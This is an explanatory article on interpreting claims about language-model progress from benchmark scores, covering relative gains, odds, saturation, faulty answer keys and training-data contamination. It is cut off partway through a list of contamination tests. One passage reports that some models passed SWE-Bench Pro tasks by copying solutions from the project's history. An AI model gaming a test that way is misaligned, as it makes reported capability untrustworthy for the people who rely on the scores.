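# Measuring the growth of language model capability from benchmark scores, and what a claim such as "35 percent a year" means

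## Benchmark scores and the different meanings of a 35 percent gain

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can write, answer questions and produce working code. Researchers compare models with each other, and with those of earlier years, by giving them benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule. People often use the scores to sum up the speed of progress in one number, such as "language models are improving by 35 percent a year" (an example with no known published source). Readers need to know what such a number is a percentage of, because people divide the same change in scores by different things. The same two test scores can yield a gain of 14 points, or of 23, 35, 76 or 93 percent, all arithmetically correct.

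### From test items to a claim about growth

Researchers call a single question or task in a benchmark an item, and items differ a great deal. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), part of a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes two well-known benchmarks. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 software problems from real programming projects, each requiring a change to existing code.

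Benchmarks are usually scored by accuracy, the proportion of items a model gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact items in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which those items could have come. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not detectably in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions happened to get into the test. People who talk about growing capability nearly always mean something at least as broad as generalized accuracy.

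A frontier model is one that scores at or near the best of its date, and most growth claims follow the frontier. Somebody picks a test or several, takes the best score at one date and the best at a later date, and turns the difference into a percentage. If the two dates are not twelve months apart, a further conversion gives a rate per year. A reader can check the result only if its author states:

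- which tests, down to the version. SWE-bench alone comes as a full set, a smaller "Lite" subset and a "Verified" subset that human annotators filtered.
- which models. The record score at each date makes one series and the typical model on sale makes another. Some progress leaves the score where it was: the smallest model to pass 60 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.
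- which dates, to the month, since "2023 to 2024" can mean anything from a few weeks to almost two years.
- which conditions: the wording of the prompt, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and who ran the test.
- which formula.

Test conditions can affect a score as much as a year of progress does. At the launch of Gemini Ultra, Google reported an MMLU score obtained with a prompting technique that other developers did not use, which made comparison with their scores unreliable. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent within the benchmark's spending limit and 87.5 percent with a computing budget above it. The same model therefore gained nearly 12 points, or 16 percent of the lower score. Stanford HAI notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers first announced, though it assumes in its AI Index that company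 figures are accurate.

Official guidance does not yet settle much of this, so there is no agreed formula for the percentage in a growth claim. In January 2026 NIST released a draft on choosing, running and reporting benchmark evaluations. In the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". An international evaluation network, NAAIMES (2026), published a best-practice document in July that does not cover how to interpret results.

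### One rise in score, worked five ways

Suppose that the average score of frontier models on some set of tests goes from 40 to 54 percent in a year.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 54 − 40 | 14 points |
| Relative gain | 14 ÷ 40 | 35 percent |
| Cut in errors | (60 − 46) ÷ 60 | 23 percent |
| Rise in the odds of success | (54 ÷ 46) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 1.76 | 76 percent |
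| Relative gain after correction for guessing, four options | (38.7 − 20) ÷ 20 | 93 percent |

A gain in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. The relative gain divides that difference by the starting value, and it is the only line of the table that gives 35. It depends on the starting score as much as on the improvement. A gain of 14 points would be a relative gain of 70 percent from a starting score of 20 percent, but 20 percent from a starting score of 70 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a 14-point gain on MathArena, which tests models on newly released mathematics contests. Accuracy rose from about 83 percent in November 2025 to 97 percent in December, a relative gain of 17 percent. The same improvement reduced the share of wrong answers from 17 percent to 3 percent, a cut of 82 percent.

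Whether to count successes or failures depends on how the model is used. Someone who pays per finished task would naturally compare 54 successes with 40. Someone who has to find and repair every failure will care more about the drop from 60 failures to 46, which is an improvement of 23 percent.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here they rise from 0.667 (40/60) to 1.174 (54/46), a factor of 1.76, or 76 percent. The success rate rises by 35 percent while the failure rate falls by 23 percent, but the odds change by the same factor whichever outcome is counted, since the odds of failure fall by a factor of 1.76. Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, which here rises from −0.41 to 0.16. Equal steps in the log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors.

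Guessing changes the starting value. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25 percent. The standard correction subtracts the chance score and rescales what is left:

corrected score = (score − chance score) ÷ (100 − chance score)

With a chance score of 25, a raw score of 40 becomes 20 percent when corrected for guessing. A model that can answer 20 questions in 100 and guesses blindly at the other 80 will get about 20 of those right, for a raw score of 40. A raw 54 becomes 38.7, so the relative gain is 93 percent. The correction is rough because it assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses blindly, when in practice it can often rule out one or two options. Where the answers are free text and guesses are rarely right, there is little to correct and the gain stays at about 35 percent.

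All of these figures have a margin of error that headlines leave out. According to NIST, a valid way to calculate the standard error for generalized accuracy is to divide the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. On a 100-item test, if the two models' answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval around the 35 percent gain runs from about zero to 82 percent. With 1,000 items, it runs from 23 to 48 percent. Because both models face the same items, pairing their answers in the analysis would usually narrow these ranges, but the second digit of "35" still means very little on a small test.

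### What happens if the gain repeats

A reader may take "35 percent a year" to mean compound growth, like an interest rate that would double a sum in about 2.3 years. A score that measures the percentage of correct answers cannot grow this way for long, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. Starting from 40 percent, it would rise to 54 percent after one year, 72.9 percent after two and 98.4 percent after three, and would have to reach 133 percent after four.

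Once a model scores above 74.1 percent on a test, no successor can improve on that score by 35 percent in relative terms, however much better it is. For example, a 35 percent gain on a score of 80 percent would require a score of 108 percent, and a perfect score would be a gain of only 25 percent.

Holding one of the other measures constant gives different scores in later years. All the rows below start with the same first-year rise, from 40 to 54.

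| What stays constant each year | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gain, 35 percent | 40 | 54 | 72.9 | 98.4 | 132.9 |
| Gain in points, 14 | 40 | 54 | 68 | 82 | 96 |
| Rise in odds, 76 percent | 40 | 54 | 67.4 | 78.4 | 86.5 |
| Cut in errors, 23 percent | 40 | 54 | 64.7 | 73.0 | 79.3 |

By the third year the forecasts differ by 25 points. The forecast with a constant gain in points also exceeds 100, a year after the one with a constant relative gain. Constant odds growth and constant error reduction never reach 100, so both are possible, but that doesn't make them likely.

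Some published charts fit exponential curves to benchmark scores that cannot exceed 100 percent. In *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, splained examined several such charts by Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School. One showed GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares models' work with that of human professionals. Its fitted curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87 percent on March 5, 2026, so it would pass 100 around April 21. Another curve, for the hardest subset of GPQA, had already reached 100, and the chart continued it as a flat line. The objection to these curves is sound, but splained also takes the flattening of the scores as evidence that improvement itself is slowing. That inference is weaker, because a score with a maximum of 100 has to flatten near the top however the models' abilities are changing.

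### The AI Index gains, in points and in percent

Stanford HAI's AI Index provides published examples. Its 2025 edition led the chapter on technical performance with one-year gains on three benchmarks introduced in 2023: GPQA, SWE-bench and MMMU (college-level questions that combine text with images). The 2026 edition led with a gain of 30 percentage points "in a single year" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,700 very hard questions across dozens of academic subjects. It gives the starting score there only as under 10 percent, but the 2025 edition lists 8.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1. The GPQA scores are for its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. Stanford HAI states the gains in points or gives the two scores, and the remaining columns are calculated from those scores.

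| Benchmark | Start | End | Points | Relative gain | Cut in errors | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4 | 78.2 | 18.8 | 32 percent | 46 percent | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8 | 87.7 | 48.9 | 126 percent | 80 percent | 11 |
| SWE-bench | 4.4 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 1,530 percent | 70 percent | 55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8 | 38.3 | 29.5 | 335 percent | 32 percent | 6.4 |

The order of the benchmarks depends on the column. GPQA shows more progress than Humanity's Last Exam in points but less in relative gain. MMMU comes last in points, yet its errors fell by a larger share than those on Humanity's Last Exam. The only relative gain near 35 percent is MMMU's, while another benchmark gained more than 1,500 percent over much the same year. GPQA is a four-option test, so the correction for guessing applies there too. It lowers the scores from 38.8 and 87.7 to 18.4 and 83.6,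 which raises the relative gain to 354 percent.

The two scores in the SWE-bench row come from different sets of problems. The starting score of 4.4 percent is for SWE-bench as it stood at the end of 2023, while the 71.7 percent that OpenAI's o3 reportedly reached is for the Verified subset, so some of the difference may come from the filtering. When the starting score is low, such a mismatch can greatly change the relative gain. As a hypothetical example, if the 2023 model would have solved 8.8 percent of the Verified problems, the gain in points would shrink only from 67.3 to 62.9, but the relative gain would fall from 1,530 to 715 percent.

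Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started low by design. Its makers tried candidate questions on the leading models of the time and rejected any that a model could answer. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it means the starting score of 8.8 reflects the filter as well as the models' ability. The relative gain of 335 percent does too, because it is calculated by dividing by that score.

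GPQA shows the opposite problem one year later. The 2026 edition puts the best accuracy on GPQA Diamond at 93 percent, up from 87.7. That is a gain of 5.3 points, or 6 percent in relative terms, compared with a relative gain of 126 percent the year before. Someone looking only at relative gains would conclude that progress had almost stopped. Yet errors fell by 43 percent over the same year and the odds of a correct answer rose by 86 percent, both larger changes than in the rise from 40 to 54 percent. The test was close to saturation, the point at which top models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

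Some articles about the AI Index get the units of its figures wrong or leave them out. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* gave the gain on Humanity's Last Exam as 30 percent. The gain was 30 percentage points; a 30 percent gain would be a rise from 8.8 to about 11.4. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that performance on SWE-bench Verified jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent in one year. That claim comes from a sentence in the AI Index about a chart that Stanford HAI had scaled to human performance, so 100 percent means matching the human baseline, and scores above 100 are possible. The same chapter reproduces a leaderboard for February 2026 on which the top score is 76.8 percent of problems solved.

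None of these conversions shows whether the underlying scores are sound, and any error in those scores carries through to every column of the table. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, repeat the gains of 48.9 and 67.3 points but argue that readers should discount them, partly because models seem to have memorised some of the SWE-bench material.

### Percentages need a true zero

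In one place the AI Index uses percentages where points would have been safer. The Arena leaderboard asks people to vote between pairs of answers and uses the votes to give models ratings similar to chess Elo ratings. In March 2026 the top closed model was rated 1,503 and the top open-weight model, whose parameters are published for anyone to run, was rated 1,454. Stanford HAI gives the gap as 49 points, or 3.4 percent. But the predicted share of votes depends only on the difference between ratings, and the zero of the scale is a convention. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the percentage gap to 2.0 percent and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 10.8 percent, without changing any prediction.

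The general rule comes from the theory of measurement scales. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which transformations of the numbers preserve their information. Three of these types matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Survey answers are the usual example, with "strongly agree" ranked above "agree" and "agree" above "neutral". Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *On Measurement Scales* that nobody knows whether the distances between these answers are equal. An interval scale also has equal steps, as with temperature in degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, a point at which there is none of the quantity. Examples are length and temperature in kelvins, which starts from absolute zero.

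A percentage change describes the quantity itself only on a ratio scale. If a day warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number rises by 100 percent. The same warming is a rise of 36 percent in Fahrenheit (50 to 68 degrees) and 3.5 percent in kelvins (283.15 to 293.15). Celsius and Fahrenheit put their zeros at arbitrary points, and the equation for converting between them has the form x′ = ax + b, where the added constant b moves the zero and so changes the ratios between values. In a passage reproduced in Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations*, Stevens used the same two scales to conclude that it is "meaningless" to call one value on such a scale twice another. His later table from 1959, discussed in Wright's *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists "percent variation" only for ratio scales.

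The correction for guessing is an equation of this kind. For a four-option test, it multiplies the score by 4/3 and subtracts 33.3, which moves the zero from "no correct answers" to "no better than chance". That shift alone turned the 35 percent gain into 93 percent. A test score has a true zero when it is a count of correct answers, so a model that goes from 40 to 54 has given 35 percent more correct answers. Calling the model 35 percent more capable would require a true zero for capability as well.

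## Why equal improvements give unequal score gains: floors, ceilings and faulty questions

A model that improves at a steady pace does not gain the same number of points every year on a test of fixed difficulty. Its score rises slowly while the model is very poor or very good, and faster in between.

### The S-shaped curve

On most tests a weak enough model gets nearly everything wrong and a strong enough one gets nearly everything right. With ability on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical, the line between those two models starts flat, climbs through the middle and flattens again near the top. Researchers usually describe this shape with the logistic function:

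score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are in log-odds units here. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and each further unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by e, about 2.72. Suppose a series of models starts two units below the test's difficulty and improves by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Relative gain | Cut in errors |
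|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12 | | | |
| 1 | −1 | 27 | 15 | 126 percent | 17 percent |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 23 | 86 percent | 32 percent |
| 3 | 1 | 73 | 23 | 46 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 | 2 | 88 | 15 | 20 percent | 56 percent |
| 5 | 3 | 95 | 7 | 8 percent | 60 percent |

Ability grew by the same amount each year, but the relative gain in score shrank, the relative cut in errors grew, and the gain in points rose and then fell.

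The pattern follows from the slope of the curve, which at any point equals score × (1 − score). That is 25 points per unit of ability at a score of 50 percent, but less than 5 points at 95 percent. Dividing the slope by the score gives the relative rate of gain, 1 − score, which is the share of questions the model still gets wrong. In this example, a year's progress would produce a relative gain of 35 percent only on a test where the models started at about 59 percent.

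Published scores show the same effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists scores for GPT-4 from March 2023 of 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and 1 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Neither test could have clearly distinguished GPT-4 from a slightly better or slightly worse model.

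Between OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), both at their high reasoning setting, the score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 77 to 91 percent. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a much harder test, it rose from 11 to 27 percent. The relative gains are 18 and 145 percent, but the odds of success tripled on both tests. Few pairs of models show such similar changes in odds on different tests. OpenAI's o3, which came out between the two, beat o3-mini on OTIS Mock AIME (84 percent) but not on FrontierMath (10 percent), so placing models on a single line of ability is an approximation. Epoch AI fits a version of the curve, with a separate steepness for each test, to build its capabilities index.

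### Tasks with many steps

Scores can climb even more steeply when one item requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, regardless of the others. It has a 35 percent chance of completing the whole task (0.90 to the tenth power). A successor with a 95 percent chance per step completes 60 percent of such tasks, so a relative increase of less than 6 percent in reliability per step raises the score by 72 percent.

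| Success per step | 10-step tasks completed | 50-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 10.7 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 90 percent | 34.9 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 95 percent | 59.9 percent | 7.7 percent |
| 99 percent | 90.4 percent | 60.5 percent |

On the 50-step tasks, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 95 percent multiplies the score by 15. The earlier model would more likely than not have scored zero on a benchmark of 100 such tasks, so the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly. The calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes. A model that checks its work can redo a bad step, which makes the score rise more gradually.

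Researchers have argued over how many sudden jumps in ability have this explanation. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Giving credit only when every digit is right has the same effect as scoring the ten-step task all-or-nothing. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero also did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities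 appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Jason Wei replied that the strict rule is often the right one, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, not 37. Du and colleagues raised a harder objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by their error in predicting text instead of by size, and found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until that error fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring rules. The scoring rule therefore accounts for many of the jumps, but probably not all. It still affects a yearly growth figure, because the same answers can give very different percentages with and without partial credit.

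### How fast tests fill up

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores differ only within statistical noise and are close to the highest that seems attainable. They measure saturation with the index e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks.

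Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. The share with a high index was 42.9 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret gave no visible protection, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

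The figure of 29 depends on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use the square root of the number of items in their formula, rather than the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. For a 400-item test with a best score of 90 percent and a fifth-best of 88, this gives an index of 0.96, or very high saturation. With all 400 items counted, the index would be 0.44, or moderate saturation. When they tried the full item counts, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which the leading models all do equally badly can be classed as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

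According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. MMLU lasted a little longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the top MMLU score rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. The relative gain was 97 percent over the first three years and 4 percent over the next two. Scores on some newer tests have risen much faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the top score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

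Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, went from floor to ceiling in 14 months. Its research-level problems can take specialists days or weeks. The first score below comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and the next two from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which gives the best score at launch as about 5 percent. The numbers of problems are calculated from the percentages and the size of the private test set.

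| Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3 percent | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13 percent | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 percent | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6 percent | 40 of 41 |

GPT-5 Pro doubled the July score by solving three more problems. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a difference that Epoch AI notes is not statistically significant. One problem matters just as much near the maximum score. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were 40 to 1, and one more miss would have roughly halved them, so even the log-odds give little idea of how far the model's ability exceeds the test. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

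Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are approaching the ceiling more slowly. According to Lee, the best score rose from 13.4 percent at the exam's release in early 2025 to 44.7 percent, by Google's Gemini 3.1, in April 2026. That is a relative gain of 234 percent, or 408 percent if the starting score is the 8.8 percent that Stanford HAI lists for o1. A score of 44.7 percent is on the steep part of the curve of score against ability, where one more log-odds unit of ability would add 24 points, compared with 12 points at a score of 8.8 percent. Scores could therefore rise faster even if ability keeps growing at the same pace.

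### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

Even a perfect model would fall short of 100 percent on many tests, because some of the questions are faulty. Stanford AI Lab sorts the faults into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading problems. If a share f of the questions is faulty, then:

recorded score = (1 − f) × accuracy on sound questions + f × rate of matching the key on faulty questions

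A model that answers every sound question correctly and never matches the answer key on a faulty one scores 1 − f, where f is the share of faulty questions. MMLU-Redux, an expert re-check from 2024, estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions are faulty, so Lee puts the ceiling near 93 percent. The true ceiling may be a little higher, since a model can still pick the expected option on an unclear question.

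Progress looks smaller than it is when scores are just below such a ceiling. Suppose that one model answers 95 percent of the sound MMLU questions correctly and its successor answers 99 percent, so the successor makes 80 percent fewer real errors. Their recorded scores would be 88.8 and 92.6 percent, and recorded errors would fall by only 34 percent, because most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions.

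Agreement among models can reveal wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a December preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who ran twelve models on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. One was about what happens to net exports and GDP when an American buys an imported entertainment system. The key's answer was that both fall, but the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. Reviewers could settle 63 of the 69 cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. The method rarely flags a correct key, but it misses most wrong ones. Of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected in the same set, it missed 51.

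Other auditors use a model as the judge. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing how any model had answered, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, went over every objection. The objection stood for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed (61 percent), 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 that every model had solved. About half of the 125 faulty questions were ambiguous, and 22 had plainly wrong keys. The judge is also a language model and may share blind spots with the models under test, but that would not easily explain the gap between 61 percent and zero.

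Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. But on GSM8K, where up to 5 percent of the questions were faulty, Stanford AI Lab found that revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second.

Humanity's Last Exam needed much more repair. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions of the published version. Outside experts judged each question and answer, frontier models attempted it eight times, and experts at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that ran the audit, made the decision. They accepted 668 questions as they stood. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions, some with changes only to the worked solution. The auditors could not settle the other 689. They ran the same models on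 the text-only questions before and after the repairs, with these results for four of them:

| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 | 48.2 | 7.78 | 19 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 | 43.3 | 9.95 | 30 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90 | 36.4 | 11.50 | 46 percent |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.94 | 29.0 | 9.06 | 45 percent |

The models are the same in both columns, so editing the test alone produced relative gains as large as a headline claim of "35 percent a year". The auditors used frontier models to help find suspect questions, so their edits may favour answers that models already gave, which makes the size of the effect somewhat uncertain.

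A model can still pass some faulty tasks. When OpenAI reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and a human researcher together judged 200 of them flawed, and five software developers working separately counted 249. If no model could pass a flawed task, the ceiling would be 73 percent on the first count and 66 percent on the second, yet the top score was already 80.3 percent. Some tests were too strict, such as a hidden test that required two spaces where the task description asked for one. Others were so lax that incomplete solutions passed, and The Decoder reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's history. OpenAI had backed SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew its endorsement.

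Questions written by experts can also be faulty. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. In June, Epoch AI released a new version, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If none of those 19 was solvable as written, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38 percent was about three-fifths of that maximum. Part of the later jump to 97.6 percent would then come from the repairs.

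Most audits of this kind are still one-off projects, but Epoch AI began an ongoing programme, Benchmark Reviews, in the autumn of 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

### Why new tests start near zero

When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers replace it with a harder one. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give scores above 90 percent on MMLU as the reason for creating Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The exam's makers left out questions that models could already answer, and makers of other new tests commonly do the same.

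This kind of selection can create an apparent gain by itself. For example, two equally good models, A and B, might each answer 400 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, with 200 of those questions in common. If the test's makers discard every question that A answered correctly, 600 remain. A now scores zero, while B, which answered 200 of them correctly, scores 33 percent. If B comes out a few months after A, a chart of scores over time will show a large gain that isn't real. Filtering with several models, as Humanity's Last Exam did, reduces the effect but does not remove it, since even a model used for filtering will get some of the remaining questions right on a second try.

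The filter also keeps faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, however easy the question is. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 candidates have wrong keys and that the filtering model answers 90 percent of the sound ones correctly. The filter keeps 97 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3 to 24 percent. If the model answered 97 percent of the sound questions correctly, about half of the questions kept would be faulty. Human reviewers then have to catch the faulty questions, but those for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The audit by Zhai and colleagues is consistent with this. On the questions whose wording or answer they corrected, models' scores rose from 8–20 percent to 43–52 percent, higher than their scores on the corrected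 test as a whole, so some of those questions had probably been fairly easy from the start.

A test can be easy for people and still give models very low scores. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games that people can solve without prior knowledge. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports early scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's score was 139 percent higher, even though both models failed the test almost completely. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google similarly asks the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, to extend a benchmark of elementary questions.

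Scores on *FrontierMath Erdős*, a companion to FrontierMath by Adamczewski and Bloom, start near the floor. The companion contains 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, and each AI system had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had missed one problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4, solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. A successor that solves four will show a relative gain of 100 percent.

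## Contamination and training towards the test

A score can also rise because the model met the test, or something close to it, during training. Developers train language models on text from across the internet, and most benchmarks are on the internet too, often with their answers. Researchers call the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data contamination. Copying and three related practices can push a score above the general ability that people take it to measure:

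- The training data contain test items word for word. The model can recall answers, so its score overstates what it can do with new questions. This is a measurement error.
- The training data contain reworded or translated copies. This is mostly an error too, though a model may learn a method from the copies that works on similar questions.
- The developer trains the model on tasks of the same kind, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions. The model really does learn something, but the skill may be narrow.
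- The developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result. The model has learned nothing extra, and part of the published score is luck.

### How many points exposure is worth

Researchers can measure the effect by contaminating a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.5 percent on six mathematics and science benchmarks. After fine-tuning with 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, it averaged 53.3 percent. Contamination alone raised the average by 25 percent in relative terms. The contaminated model still failed 60 percent of the problems from the AIME mathematics competition after training on each of them three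 times. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2 percent on the six benchmarks.

Reworded copies can have as large an effect. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few models whose training data is public, for examples that would teach a model to solve a test item, however different the wording. They found at least one for 76 percent of the items in a test of competition programming and for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the exercises are common programming tasks. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of code will contain many such functions, and a model that learns from them is arguably just learning to program.

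Spiesberger and colleagues then split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half. With either kind of copy, accuracy on both halves rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, a relative gain of about 32 percent. On a separate set of detective puzzles the model stayed at about 28 percent, so the improvement seems not to have spread. This is weak evidence, though, because the model's score was so close to chance (24 percent).

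In a more realistic version of the experiment, reworded copies made up 5 percent of 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR they had not seen than the same models trained on clean data. However, Spiesberger and colleagues based the number of copies on MBPP and found no natural copies of MuSR in the Olmo data. This gain shows what contamination at that rate could do, but it is not an estimate for any benchmark in use.

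### Ways of detecting contamination

Developers usually look for text that appears in both the test and the training data. They cut each test item into short overlapping strings and remove any training document that contains one. OpenAI used strings of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Some developers also search for near-duplicates and compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items.

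String matching misses rewordings and translations. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), it also misses fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and training examples that other models generated. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the reworded copies they had found, and the best filter removed 6.5 percent. All the filters together removed 11 percent of the copies for the competition programming test and 0.6 percent of those for MBPP. Filtering can also fail on exact copies. One of the Olmo 3 training sets contained at least 49.5 percent of a logic-puzzle benchmark word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Outsiders could find it only because the data were public, and most developers of leading models keep their training data secret.

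Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test that needs no access to the training data. Benchmark makers publish their items in a fixed order, which usually has no meaning. The test looks for a model that prefers this order:

1. Join the items into one text in the published order, and compute the log-probability that the model assigns to the text.
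2. Shuffle the items many times and compute the average log-probability of the shuffled texts.
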